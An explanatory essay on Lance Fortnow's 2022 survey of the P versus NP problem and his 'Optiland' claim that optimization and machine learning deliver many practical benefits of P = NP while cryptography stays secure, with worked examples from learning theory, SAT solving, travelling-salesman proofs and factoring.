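# Lance Fortnow's "Fifty Years of P vs. NP" and the claim that machine learning delivers much of what P = NP promised

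## The P versus NP problem and what Fortnow's article argues

*Fifty Years of P vs. NP and the Possibility of the Impossible* is a ten-page survey by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, published in the January 2022 issue of Communications of the ACM, the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery. It covers the best-known open problem in computer science, which is whether P = NP, meaning that a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Most complexity theorists believe the answer is no. Fortnow argues that better optimization methods and machine learning are nevertheless bringing us many of the benefits of P = NP without breaking the codes that P = NP would break. He calls such a world Optiland.

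### Finding a solution and checking one

Fortnow's article explains the problem with the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other, in a passage reproduced in Eponymous Pickle's *P vs NP* (2021). A computer can easily check a proposed group by looking up each of its 44,850 pairs, but trying every possible group is infeasible. Even among 1,000 people there are more than 10^263 groups of 300, and a machine that had tested a billion groups a second since the Big Bang would have tested fewer than 10^27 of them. Fortnow writes that nobody knows of a method significantly faster than trying all the groups, or whether one exists.

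P is the class of problems that some algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the input's length. If the length is n, an algorithm that takes n^3 steps qualifies, but one that takes 2^n steps does not. For n = 100, a computer running a billion steps a second would finish the first in a millisecond and the second in about 40 trillion years. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions an algorithm can check in polynomial time. The letters stand for "nondeterministic polynomial time" (not "non-polynomial"), after an imaginary machine that always guesses right. Every problem in P is also in NP, and the P versus NP problem is whether every problem in NP is also in P.

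Strictly speaking, both classes consist of yes-or-no questions, such as "is there a group of 300 mutual friends?" This restriction matters little, because anyone who can answer the question quickly can also find the group quickly. They remove one user and ask again, put that user back only if the answer changes to no, and repeat this for each remaining user on the list. The users left at the end are the group.

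The central problem in the theory is satisfiability, or SAT. The input is a logical formula whose variables can each be true or false, and the question is whether some choice of values makes the whole formula true. For example, "(x or y) and (not x or z) and (not y or not z)" is true when x and z are true and y is false, and one pass through the formula confirms it. But n variables allow 2^n choices, which is too many to try when n is large.

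Many other problems, including the Facebook question, can be written as SAT problems. Suppose there are 300 numbered seats and one variable for each combination of a seat and a user, which is true if that user sits there. For 1,000 users, that makes 300,000 variables. The formula requires that every seat has somebody in it, that nobody takes two seats, and that two users who are not friends never both sit down. Some choice of values makes this formula true exactly when there are 300 users who are all friends with one another, so a fast algorithm for SAT would also answer the Facebook question.

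A problem in NP is NP-complete if every other problem in NP can be translated into it efficiently, as the friends problem was into SAT. A fast algorithm for one NP-complete problem would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. The friends problem, which theorists call Clique, is NP-complete when the size of the group is part of the input. Other examples are deciding whether a map can be coloured with three colours so that no neighbours match, and the yes-or-no version of the travelling salesman problem (the search for the shortest round trip through a list of cities). Fortnow puts the number of NP-complete problems at tens to hundreds of thousands.

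Stephen Cook proved the first theorem of this kind, that SAT is NP-complete. He presented it on 4 May 1971 at a conference in Shaker Heights, Ohio, as Computational Complexity's *Forty Years of P v NP* (2011) recounts. He showed how to write the run of any checking program as a logical formula that some choice of values makes true exactly when the program would accept some solution. He also showed that Tautology, the question whether a formula is true under every choice of values, is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as everything in NP. He thought Tautology was a good candidate for a problem outside P and that proving this was worth "considerable effort", but nobody has done so in the fifty-five years since. The Clay Mathematics Institute has offered a million dollars since 2000 for a proof that P = NP or that P ≠ NP.

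### Two readings of the question

Fortnow distinguishes two meanings of P versus NP. One is the formal conjecture, which has a prize attached. The other, as he puts it in Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), is the intuitive notion that "everything efficiently verifiable is efficiently computable", together with what that would let us do. He thinks AI has affected the second but does not expect it to settle the first.

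Fortnow points out in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow for anyone to use, and that NP problems could be solvable in practice even if P does not equal NP. His Facebook example shows that a polynomial-time algorithm can be impractical. If the group size stays fixed at 300, trying every group among n users takes at most about n^300 steps, a fixed power of n. The question as he poses it is therefore already in P, but this algorithm is far too slow for Facebook to use.

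A proof that P = NP might not give us a new algorithm. In 1973 Leonid Levin, who developed the theory of NP-completeness alongside Cook and Richard Karp, described a procedure that runs all possible programs side by side, gives the shorter ones more time, and checks whatever they output. If P = NP, this procedure, which is easy to write down, already finds a solution to every satisfiable formula in polynomial time. But it is far too slow to use, because the slowdown doubles with each extra bit in the length of the program that finds the solution. For a program of 1,000 bits, the slowdown is a factor of about 10^301. Such a proof would win the prize but would not improve airline scheduling. The practical benefits depend on a fast algorithm, and Fortnow (2009), in *The Status of the P Versus NP Problem*, assumed one before listing any benefits: "suppose in fact we do have very quick algorithms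 for all these problems."

P ≠ NP means only that no polynomial-time algorithm solves an NP-complete problem on every input. An algorithm could still be fast on all the inputs people care about and slow only on inputs they never meet. In *AI and Intro Theory*, Fortnow (2025) describes how this has changed his teaching. Michael Garey and David Johnson's 1979 textbook has a cartoon in which an employee tells his boss that he can't solve a problem, but neither can a crowd of famous computer scientists. The lesson used to be that you gave up once you had shown a problem to be NP-complete. Fortnow now treats NP-completeness as the point at which to start trying other approaches, since good tools often solve, or nearly solve, the practical instances. Optiland needs no progress on the formal conjecture, because it requires algorithms that work well only on the inputs that matter.

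### From the 2009 survey to Optiland

Fortnow earned his doctorate at MIT in 1989 and did influential early work on interactive proofs, in which a verifier questions a more powerful prover. He was the founding dean of the College of Computing at the Illinois Institute of Technology from 2020 to 2025. He started the blog Computational Complexity in 2002 and now writes it with Bill Gasarch.

The 2009 survey came about because Moshe Vardi, then editor-in-chief of Communications of the ACM, asked for it. Fortnow's first thought was that two words would do: "Still open." He wrote a full article instead, and in one section imagined what a practical P = NP would bring:

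- Planners would schedule all transport optimally, so that people and goods moved faster and more cheaply, and manufacturers would produce more quickly with less waste.
- Learning would become easy, because a computer could find the smallest program consistent with the data. Near-perfect vision, language comprehension and translation would follow.
- Forecasts of weather, earthquakes and other natural phenomena would become much better.
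- Computers would find proofs for theorems whose proofs have a reasonable length, say under 100 pages. Whoever proved P = NP could then collect the other Clay prizes as well.

The one large loss would be public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secrets over an open network. It would become impossible because an eavesdropper can check a guessed key quickly and, if P = NP, could therefore also find it quickly. Fortnow thought the gains would outweigh this loss and wrote that they would make the whole Internet "look like a footnote in history", but he also told readers not to get their hopes up.

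Some years later Vardi asked Fortnow to update the survey. Fortnow explains in *Fifty Years of P vs. NP and the Possibility of the Impossible* (Computational Complexity, 2021) that the problem had hardly changed, while computing had changed dramatically. So he wrote a different article that looks at modern optimization and learning from the perspective of P versus NP.

Fortnow had already made the argument in a December post on Computational Complexity (2020), where he compared his old list with the technology of the day. Phones could recognize their owners' faces, answer spoken questions and translate between languages. Weather and earthquake alerts had improved more than he would have thought possible a dozen years earlier. Researchers had computed the shortest tour through nearly 50,000 British pubs. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, was nearly as accurate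 as laboratory experiments. The same techniques had done little to break cryptographic functions. He called the result "a de facto best of both worlds", although the two worlds are incompatible in complexity theory.

These examples support two different claims, which Fortnow tends to treat as one. The first is that we can solve NP-complete problems in practice, and the second is that we have the benefits we hoped to get from P = NP. Evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the other. The pub tour is a large, solved instance of an NP-complete problem. A phone that recognizes a face has not solved an NP-complete problem in any obvious sense, but it delivers something Fortnow had expected to get from solving one, by a route he did not foresee in 2009. Better weather alerts surely owe a good deal to better data and faster machines.

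The 2022 article begins with what had changed since 2009: cloud computing, smartphones, social networks, online education and, most important in Fortnow's view, the rise of data science and machine learning. In 2009, Microsoft was the only big technology firm among the ten most valuable companies. By September 2020, big technology firms held the top seven places. The number of computer science graduates in the United States had more than tripled. These figures are good evidence that computing had become important, but not that hard problems had become easier, so Fortnow needs other evidence for that claim. He then asks how far these advances bring us towards a world in which P = NP, what limits remain, and what new research they open up. He closes with recent theoretical results that came from thinking about P versus NP, though he grants that they bring us no closer to a solution.

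Fortnow describes Optiland as a world in which, almost by a miracle, we get "many of the advantages of P = NP" while avoiding some of the harm, such as the loss of cryptography. The name plays on Pessiland, the bleakest of five possible worlds that the complexity theorist Russell Impagliazzo described in 1995.

Unlike Impagliazzo's worlds, Optiland has no mathematical definition, because "in practice" has none, so no theorem could establish or refute it. The claim has also become stronger over the years. In the article, Fortnow wrote that we gain "many" of the advantages of P = NP. Computational Complexity (2024) states that we can solve "the NP-problems that come up in practice", without the "many". By June 2026 Fortnow was writing of "most of the good implications", and in *Another Step Towards Optiland*, Fortnow (2026) recalls arguing in the article that we were heading for "all of the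 goodies of P = NP". AI improved enormously between the article and 2026, so the stronger claim is not unreasonable, but the article should be judged only on its original claim.

The article made fairly modest claims for machine learning. In a passage that Fortnow quotes in that later post, he wrote that it seemed to fail at simple arithmetic, such as adding many numbers or multiplying large ones, and he suggested combining it with symbolic mathematical tools. Multiplication has a short program, so a computer that could find the smallest program consistent with its data would learn it from examples. A system that can translate French but cannot learn to multiply is therefore getting its results some other way. The other limit concerned proofs. Fortnow's "dream task" was to give an AI system one of his own papers and have it fill in the details and verify the argument. He judged this a long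 way off, but it took less than five years.

### Hardness as friction

Fortnow's article describes how much P = NP would bring, but it also makes a case for the hardness of NP-complete problems, and not only because cryptography depends on it. *Make A Trillion Dollars*, a review by Richard Lipton and Ken Regan (Lipton, 2021), reports the phrase "computational friction" and the analogy behind it, that without physical friction, movement would be too easy and we could not control it.

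The idea goes back at least to Computational Complexity's *Complexity as Friction* (2010), where Fortnow gave four examples of the effects of falling friction. Better algorithms learn more about a person from less data, which reduces privacy. Markets have flash crashes. Travellers find the cheapest flight so easily that airlines compete on price and neglect everything else about the journey. Politicians are watched more closely and lose the freedom to make difficult long-term decisions.

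Readers objected at the time that some of these examples had more to do with storage and network speed than with computational complexity, and that missing information might matter more than limited computing power. They had a point, since watching politicians more closely didn't require solving an NP-complete problem. The privacy example holds up best, because the friction there came from the difficulty of drawing conclusions from data, which better learning algorithms reduced.

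That example is also a problem for Optiland. Cryptography protects a message from people who lack the key, but it doesn't stop a learning system from inferring someone's habits from their purchases and photographs. Even if every cipher stayed secure, people could lose much of the protection that hardness used to give, and Fortnow conceded in his 2020 post that loss of privacy had already begun. "Cryptography remains unscathed" is therefore a narrower claim than "we avoid the disadvantages of P = NP".

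Fortnow now seems less attached to friction. In December 2026 he wrote that he still believes P ≠ NP and expects no proof in his lifetime, "by man or machine", but that he would prefer P = NP with an efficient algorithm. He calls worrying about the loss of cryptography "short-term thinking" compared with curing diseases, and says such an algorithm would speed up progress without the fear that language models might turn on us. Gasarch replied in the comments that civilization would first have to get through a period with its cryptography broken, and that he had doubts it would. Fortnow does not try to reconcile his preference with the view that hardness keeps markets and private lives under control, and it is hard to see how the two fit together.

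### Reception

Lipton and Regan, who run a well-known blog on the theory of computing, published the fullest response on 31 December 2021. Lipton had been Fortnow's colleague at Georgia Tech for years, so the review is a friendly one. They find two meanings of "impossible" in Fortnow's title. The first is the believed impossibility of solving NP-hard problems, which is the obstacle. The second is the seeming impossibility of settling the P versus NP question, which has led researchers to look for ways to cope with hard problems and work around them.

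They also complain, politely, that as theorists they "would like to know about the status of resolving the question", but that where a review article would normally present its most important material, Fortnow's later sections discuss "ways to make a trillion dollars by not resolving P versus NP". That is a fair description, and the 2009 survey is better for a reader who wants to know how people have tried to prove P ≠ NP. Whether this is a fault depends on what one thinks Vardi's update should have covered. Fortnow had decided there was still little to report on the formal question beyond the fact that it remained open.

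Lipton then asks when and how an algorithm must succeed to be useful. It does not have to succeed every time, or even run in polynomial time. A running time of 1.0001^n is exponential, but it is less than 3 at n = 10,000. This supports Fortnow's informal reading, but Lipton's main example counts against it. Someone attacking a cryptosystem might be content to break even a fraction of the messages. A scheduler with a 1% failure rate is still useful, but the same rate would be disastrous in a cipher. Optiland therefore requires both solvers that usually work and ciphers that practically never fail.

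Apart from that review, there is little documented response. The magazine produced a companion video, which Fortnow called "slick". His blog announcement drew six comments, all about why factoring large numbers stays hard when SAT solvers do so well. Scholarly work that builds on Optiland is hard to find, and Fortnow himself has done the most with the idea since 2022.

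## Case one: learning from data

The claim that P = NP would make learning tasks such as recognizing a cat easy rests on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Fortnow applied it in *The Status of the P Versus NP Problem* when he proposed finding the smallest program that fits the data. Taken literally, this is impossible even if P = NP, because a program may run forever and no algorithm can always tell whether it will. The argument does work for circuits, which always finish.

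### Finding the smallest rule that fits

A circuit consists of logic gates wired together, each of which turns one or two bits into a single bit. Suppose we have photographs stored as strings of bits and labelled 1 for "cat" or 0 for "no cat". We want a circuit that outputs the right label for these photographs and for new ones.

The question of whether some circuit with at most s gates gives the right label for every example is in NP, because anyone can check a proposed circuit by running it on the examples. If P = NP, a polynomial-time algorithm can answer it. Running that algorithm for different values of s gives the size of the smallest circuit that fits. Repeated questions then find the circuit itself, as they found the group of Facebook friends. The first is whether some fitting circuit of that size has a description that begins with 0. If not, the first bit is 1. With that bit fixed,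 the same kind of question gives the next one.

For example, a circuit with 200 input bits and 55 gates takes 990 bits to describe. Each gate needs 18 bits, two for its kind and eight for each of the two wires that feed it. About a thousand questions are therefore enough to pick out one circuit from 2^990 possible descriptions. Real data contain mislabelled pictures, but we could instead ask for a circuit that gets at most a given number of examples wrong, and that question is also in NP.

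Why should a short rule that fits the old examples do well on new ones? Call a rule bad if it gets more than a fraction ε of new cases wrong. A bad rule fits one random example with probability at most 1 − ε, so it fits m independent examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). If H is the set of rules under consideration and |H| is their number, the chance that any bad rule fits all the examples is at most |H|e^(−εm). To keep this chance below δ, it is enough to have

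m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)).

There are 2^1000 rules of 1,000 bits, so ln|H| is about 693.1. For 5% error and 99% confidence, ε is 0.05 and ln(1/δ) is about 4.6. The bound is 20 × 697.7, or about 13,960 examples. Raising the confidence to 99.99% adds only 92 examples, but doubling the rule's length nearly doubles the total. Short rules are safer because there are few of them, so a bad one is unlikely to fit by luck.

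The guarantee holds only if some short rule fits the data and the new cases come from the same source as the old ones. A circuit learned from photographs might fail on drawings, even if P = NP.

### What training a network does instead

A neural network is a formula with a fixed layout and a huge number of adjustable weights. Training usually starts from random weights. The computer runs the network on some examples, measures the error, works out which direction to move each weight to reduce the error, and adjusts them all slightly. It then repeats this with more examples. This method, called gradient descent, isn't guaranteed to find the best weights, and it doesn't search for the smallest network. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved in 1988 that deciding whether any weights fit the examples is NP-complete even for a network with three nodes.

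In *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?*, Fortnow (2026) connects this to Occam's razor. The best explanation of some data minimizes the sum of the length of the model's description and the mismatch between the model and the data. In machine learning, engineers more or less fix the description length when they choose the number of weights, and training reduces only the mismatch. According to Fortnow, the largest current models have about a trillion weights and are trained for months on hundreds of trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words).

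The bound above does not explain why this works. AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet picture-recognition contest in 2012, had 60 million weights. At 32 bits per weight, the bound requires nearly nine billion examples to guarantee a 15% error rate. AlexNet trained on 1.2 million and came close to that rate when allowed five guesses per picture. In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed that similar networks can fit random labels, so nothing in their design stops them from memorizing. Theorists still cannot fully explain why gradient descent so often finds rules that carry over to new data.

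People complain that nobody can see how neural networks reach their answers, and the same complaint would apply to the P = NP method. In *Complexity and Explainable AI* (2023), Fortnow points out that we could find the smallest circuit for the travelling salesman problem and "have no clue why that circuit works". The complexity theorist Ryan Williams replied that we could also find the shortest proof that it works, though we might not understand the proof. Williams is right that this would be a real advantage, at least where we can state exactly what the circuit should do. We can't do that for a task such as recognising cats, because nobody has a formal definition of a cat.

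### What cryptography rules out

Optiland has secure cryptography, which makes some kinds of learning infeasible. A pseudorandom function uses a secret key. Anyone who has the key can compute the function with a small circuit, but its outputs look random to everyone else. Such functions exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert.

Suppose an efficient algorithm could learn every small circuit from examples, and we gave it some inputs to a pseudorandom function with one bit of each output. Since a small circuit computes that bit, the algorithm would soon predict it for new inputs with about 95% accuracy. Nobody can predict real coin flips more than half the time, so the algorithm would have distinguished the function from a random one. By definition, no efficient algorithm can do that to a pseudorandom function. Using a larger network doesn't help, because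 the argument depends only on the predictions. Fortnow credits Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant with showing that learning circuits in general would break cryptography.

The examples contain plenty of information, so the obstacle is computation. A 128-bit key gives 2^128 possible rules, but by the Occam bound, 1,867 examples are enough. If P = NP, we could quickly find a rule that fits the examples. Without a shortcut, a machine that tries a billion keys a second would need about 10^22 years to try them all.

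A pseudorandom generator can stretch a 128-bit key into a million bits that look random. The key determines every bit, so in principle the output is almost all pattern. Fortnow proves that if an efficient model describes this output at least as well as pure chance does, the model must itself be almost identical to pure chance.

The proof uses the model's surprise at a string, which is the base-2 logarithm of one over the probability that the model gives it. Under pure chance the surprise is always a million bits. Suppose the model's average surprise on the generator's output is no higher than that. Its average on truly random strings must then be practically the same, or else the surprise could be used to tell the two sources apart. But only a model very close to pure chance can average a million bits on truly random strings. Fortnow thinks machine learning handles complexity in general by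 treating whatever a model can't compute as random and giving probabilities for it.

Theorists have also found cases where we gain something whether a problem turns out to be hard or easy. A complexity researcher who writes as kitten_hat explains one in *It's Hard* (2023), a MetaFilter discussion. A detector that only reports whether some reasonably small circuit fits a set of random labelled examples would be enough for learning. If we replace the true labels with coin flips one at a time, the detector's answer will tend to change from yes to no at some point. The change gives a slight hint about which labels are right, and known methods can combine such hints into a good predictor.

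SciLogs' *On Trial* explains that the better-known minimum circuit size problem starts from a complete truth table, which lists the function's output for every possible input. With 200 input bits, the table would have about 10^60 rows, so the detector is much closer to real learning. A fast algorithm for a related problem, about how far data can be compressed, would give us the detector, but if that problem is hard enough, secure cryptography exists. The researcher expects this work to matter more for cryptography than for practical machine learning, because an algorithm that finds any small circuit that fits "seems almost too good to be true".

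So Optiland can't have all the benefits of P = NP if learning is one of them, but this doesn't contradict the article's claim of "many". Nobody designed faces or French sentences to hide their patterns, so the theorem doesn't determine how well a computer can learn them.

### Vision, language and proteins

In his 2009 survey, Fortnow wrote that P = NP would bring "near perfect" vision, and machine learning has since roughly achieved this on standard tests. The best error rate in the ImageNet contest fell from AlexNet's 15.3% in 2012 to 3.6% in 2015, compared with about 5% for a person who had practised the task. Face recognition, one of Fortnow's examples in 2020, improved even more. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology found that the best programs failed in 4% of searches through a large set of portraits in 2014 and in 0.2% in 2018.

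Translation has gone much the same way. The 2025 report from WMT, the main annual machine translation contest, is subtitled "Time to Stop Evaluating on Easy Test Sets". Results are worse for the many languages with little written text. P = NP would be of limited help there, because a faster search can get more out of the available examples but can't supply new ones.

Fortnow also suggested in 2020 that GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, could be viewed as a form of universal prior. A universal prior gives every string a probability that depends on the programs that produce it, with short programs counting most. It is an idealized form of Occam's razor, and no computer can calculate it exactly. The comparison overstates GPT-3's abilities. A universal prior would learn multiplication from a modest number of examples, but GPT-3 got only 29% of two-digit multiplications right.

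AlphaFold is the best of the 2020 examples. The 2009 survey listed optimal protein threading, the problem of finding the best way to fit a new protein's sequence onto a known shape, as NP-complete. In the CASP contest, programs predict protein structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published. AlphaFold's typical error in the 2020 round was about one ångström, roughly the width of an atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best entry. DeepMind has since released predictions for more than 200 million proteins, and two of AlphaFold's creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

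But AlphaFold didn't solve an NP-complete problem in general. It learned from around 170,000 known structures, and evolution had already favoured proteins that fold reliably. Its success doesn't show that it could predict the structure of an artificial sequence built to be hard to fold, but biologists seldom need to do that.

### Weather and earthquakes

Machine learning has improved weather forecasts. Google DeepMind's GenCast (2024) beat the leading physics-based ensemble, run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, on 97.2% of 1,320 measures of accuracy. The European Centre put its own machine-learned model into operation in February 2025 and reported gains of up to 20% on some measures. America's weather agency followed in December 2025 with a model that needs about 0.3% of the computing power of its conventional one.

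These models learned from decades of past weather, reconstructed from observations with the help of a physics-based model, so they add to the older science and haven't replaced it. Even if P = NP, forecasts would still be limited, because small errors in measuring today's atmosphere grow quickly and no algorithm can recover what the instruments missed.

The evidence on earthquakes is much weaker, because it is mostly about warnings, which are very useful but go out only after the earthquake has begun. An earthquake sends out a fast, mild wave at around six kilometres a second and a slower, more damaging one at about three and a half. Sensors near the source detect the first wave and send an alert ahead of the second. The slower wave takes about 29 seconds to reach a city 100 kilometres away, so if detection takes eight seconds, people there get about 20 seconds to take cover. Richard Allen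 and colleagues reported in 2025 that Google's system, which uses the motion sensors in Android phones, had helped raise the number of people with access to such alerts from 250 million in 2019 to 2.5 billion.

An earthquake prediction would give the time, place and size beforehand, and the US Geological Survey says no scientist has ever predicted a major earthquake. The most hopeful result is probably a seven-month trial in China by researchers at the University of Texas at Austin (2023). Their program correctly forecast 14 earthquakes about a week ahead, to within roughly 200 miles, with one miss and eight false alarms. The result is interesting, but the sample is small and comes from a region with frequent earthquakes. P = NP might not have done better, because the data may not contain the signals needed for a prediction.

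### Arithmetic

Fortnow conceded in his 2022 article that machine learning seemed to fail at simple arithmetic. The University of Chicago's *Why can’t powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?* describes later research into the reason by Xiaoyan Bai, Chenhao Tan and colleagues. They trained small language models, with two to twelve layers, to multiply two four-digit numbers and give the answer directly. Every model scored below 1%. To get the middle digits right, a model has to keep track of many partial products and carries, and ordinary training got stuck before any model learned to do this.

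Another training method starts with the intermediate steps written out and gradually removes them, so that the model has to do them internally. A model trained this way scored 100%. The team then returned to the two-layer model that had failed and also trained it to keep track of the running sums. It reached 99%. So a two-layer network could represent multiplication, but gradient descent had not found the right weights without this extra goal.

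The P = NP method would have needed no hint. Any four-digit number fits in 14 bits, and a circuit that multiplies two 14-bit numbers by the schoolbook method takes about 1,060 gates, which can be described in about 25,500 bits. By the Occam bound, roughly 354,000 of the 81 million possible pairs, less than half a percent, would be enough examples for 95% accuracy.

The failure matters less than it did in 2022, because a model can now write a short program to do the multiplication and run it. Fortnow compares this with how people handle the same task. Running a program also avoids a limit of the networks, which have only about a hundred layers and so can't carry out a long calculation in one pass. This is close to the article's suggestion of combining machine learning with symbolic tools. But the model learned the method from descriptions of what people worked out long ago, not from examples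 of products.

Models can also use code to look for rules nobody has written down. In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025), a language model proposes programs, a computer scores them, and the best ones become the starting point for the next round. AlphaEvolve is the closest machine learning has come to the search Fortnow described in 2009, though it isn't guaranteed to find the smallest program that fits, or any program that fits.

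## Case two: solving hard search problems while cryptography holds

Unlike AlphaEvolve, some older search methods come with guarantees. When a SAT solver finishes, it has either found a solution or proved that there is none. A travelling-salesman program finishes with a tour and a proof that no other is shorter. These programs are the best evidence that we can solve NP-complete problems in practice, and they owe very little to machine learning.

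### How a SAT solver avoids most of the search

The leading solvers use conflict-driven clause learning, or CDCL, which dates from the mid-1990s. The input is a list of clauses, all of which must be true. Take these four:

- not a, or b
- not a, or c
- not b, or not c, or d
- not b, or not c, or not d

There are 16 ways to assign true or false to the four variables. Suppose the solver guesses that a is true. The first clause then forces b to be true, and the second forces c to be true. Now the third clause requires d to be true and the fourth requires it to be false, which is a contradiction.

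A simple backtracking program would undo the guess and carry on. A CDCL solver also works out why the guess failed. Together, the last two clauses imply that b and c can't both be true, but the first two imply that both are true if a is. So a must be false, and the solver adds "not a" to the list as a new clause. This removes eight of the 16 possibilities. With a false, the first two clauses hold automatically, and setting b to false satisfies the other two.

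The saving is much larger in a bigger formula. If the program had guessed values for 20 unrelated variables before it reached a, backtracking could hit the same contradiction once for every combination of those values, or more than a million times. The new clause doesn't mention those 20 variables, so a CDCL solver hits the contradiction only once. The "learning" in the name is logical deduction and involves no training data.

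If the formula has no solution, the learned clauses form a proof that it has none. Some formulas have no short proof of this kind. One example encodes the obviously false claim that n + 1 pigeons fit into n holes with no two sharing. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that the number of steps needed to refute it this way grows exponentially with n. A plain CDCL solver can't refute it for even a few dozen pigeons.

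### What the solvers achieve

Researchers enter their solvers in a regular competition. In 2026 the best single-core program solved 276 problems with a limit of 5,000 seconds each, according to *Our FLoC 2026* (2026) by SAtRes, a research group in Karlsruhe. That program combined a CDCL solver, Kissat, with a tool that looks for symmetries, such as the interchangeable pigeons in a pigeonhole problem. The group's own solver, Mallob, solved 300 problems on 32 cores in up to 1,000 seconds each, and 301 on 800 cores in up to 200 seconds each.

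These results are impressive, but they don't mean that failure is rare. According to SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks*, the organizers planned to use between 300 and 600 problems, so 276 would be between 46% and 92% of them. Going from 32 cores to 800 gave Mallob five times as much total processor time per problem, but it solved only one more. Parallel programs waste some of that time, but exponentially hard problems would also produce such a small gain.

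The figures also depend on how the organizers choose the problems. Under the rules in SAT Competition (2026), each team in the main track submits 20 new problems. At least half must take an older solver more than a minute but be solvable by the team's own solver within an hour. A set chosen this way is good for comparing solvers, but we can't use it to estimate how often they fail on the problems an engineer needs to solve.

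The SAT Competition (2026) home page attributes recent progress in SAT solving to new algorithms, better heuristics and refined implementation. Machine learning has played a small part. The 2021 winner, for example, used a simple rule from reinforcement learning to switch between two ways of choosing the next variable.

### The shortest tour of the pubs

The pub tour in Fortnow's 2020 post visits 49,687 pubs and is 63,739,687 metres long. William Cook and three colleagues proved that no tour is even a metre shorter (University of Waterloo, *UK49687*). A program called LKH had found the optimal tour within four days of receiving the distances. It improves a route through small changes and combines good routes into better ones. The project used 250 years of processor time, nearly all of it on the proof.

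The proof relies on linear programming, a fast method for minimizing a total subject to simple numerical rules. The computer gives each link between two pubs a value from 0 to 1, where 1 means the tour uses the link and fractions are allowed. The values at each pub must add up to 2, because a tour arrives once and leaves once. But if there are two distant clusters of three pubs, the shortest way to obey this rule is to walk two separate triangles. The computer therefore adds a rule that the values of the links between the clusters must add up to at least 2, and solves the problem again. Every real tour obeys all these rules, so no tour can be shorter than the minimum length the computer finds.

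After about 50 years of processor time, this lower bound had reached 63,732,189 metres, so the LKH tour was at most 7.5 kilometres, or about 0.012%, too long. To close the gap, the program repeatedly split the possible tours into those that used a particular link and those that didn't, and it discarded any group whose lower bound ruled out a better tour. This took another 200 years of processor time and 557,271 subproblems, but the first few days had been enough to find a good route.

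The team has since solved larger problems, including tours of 57,912 Dutch monuments in 2021 and 81,998 South Korean bars in 2025. University of Waterloo's *korea81998* describes the bar tour, which would take 178 days to walk, as the largest problem with real road distances solved to proven optimality. The computation took 44 years of processor time, less than a fifth of what the pubs took, because the team spent more effort on each subproblem and needed only 2,121 of them. In University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation*, the team wonders whether the new strategy was better or just lucky on this example.

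The method goes back to a 1954 paper by George Dantzig, Ray Fulkerson and Selmer Johnson. Neither LKH nor Concorde, the program that produced the proofs, depends on machine learning. Fortnow credited optimization alongside machine learning, so these results support his article but not the stronger claim that machine learning brought us this part of what P = NP would give us.

That may be starting to change. GPT-6.2 Astra, an OpenAI language model, proved that the best known solutions to three open problems in MIPLIB, a standard library of optimization problems, were optimal. The proofs took between 11 and 34 minutes, according to Radar Digital's *GPT-6.2 Astra solves mathematical optimization challenges* (2026).

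Some inputs are hard for Concorde too. Vercesi and Buchanan (2026), in *TSP instances that require exponentially many subtour elimination constraints*, constructed sets of points in the plane that need exponentially many of the cluster rules. With any smaller collection of rules, the shortest solution is a set of disconnected loops. Concorde can handle 81,998 bars, but its running time on these constructed examples grows exponentially.

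### Five possible worlds

Impagliazzo's 1995 paper sorted the possibilities according to how hard NP problems are and how much cryptography we can have. Quanta Magazine's *Which Computational Universe Do We Live In?* gives a readable account of his five worlds:

- Algorithmica: P = NP, or something equally useful is true, and cryptography is impossible.
- Heuristica: some NP problems are hard in the worst case, but all of them are easy on average.
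- Pessiland: some NP problems are hard on average, but there are no one-way functions, so we get hardness without cryptography.
- Minicrypt: one-way functions exist, which allows secret-key ciphers and digital signatures, but public-key cryptography doesn't.
- Cryptomania: public-key cryptography exists as well.

Optiland looks like Heuristica and Cryptomania at the same time. Fortnow wrote in his 2020 post on the Computational Complexity blog that complexity theory "tells us those worlds are incompatible", which is true under Impagliazzo's definitions. In Heuristica, NP problems are easy on average for every distribution of inputs that a computer can generate quickly. Encrypted messages are one such distribution, because a computer can quickly pick random keys and encrypt messages with them. Finding the key is an NP problem, so an algorithm that was fast on average would break nearly every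 message.

Fortnow reconsidered Heuristica in *Rethinking Heuristica* (Computational Complexity, 2024). Cryptography rules out algorithms that solve all NP problems easily on average, but it doesn't rule out algorithms that solve the ones we meet in practice. An airline's scheduling problems don't contain encrypted messages, so a program could solve all of them and still be unable to break a cipher. Despite its name, Heuristica never described real-world problem solving, and Fortnow suggested that we might need a new world, perhaps called Practica.

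A reader had already made much the same point in a comment on the 2020 post. The simplex method for linear programming is fast on practical problems but takes exponential time on some artificial ones. The reader suggested that NP-complete problems might have a similar algorithm, and that cryptographers could use exactly the cases where it fails to hide their messages. Nothing in complexity theory rules this out. The two halves of Optiland are therefore compatible, but only because "in practice" replaces a precise standard with a vague one.

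### Why factoring resists

The security of RSA, a widely used public-key system, depends on the difficulty of finding the two primes whose product is a given large number. In 2020 researchers factored a 250-digit number using about 2,700 years of processor time. That is more than ten times as much as the pub tour took, although the pub problem involves more than a billion distances. RSA numbers now usually have 617 digits, and the standard estimate for the best known method suggests that factoring one would take roughly 200 billion times as long.

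Readers of Fortnow's blog offered several explanations for why cryptography holds while other hard search problems get solved. Gradually improving an approximate answer works for the travelling salesman problem, because a tour that is 1% too long is still useful, but it doesn't work for factoring, because a number close to a factor is no help. Ciphers are also designed to be hard to break, while the stops on a tour, such as English pubs, weren't placed to make the shortest route hard to find. The factoring problems that arise in practice are the hard ones.

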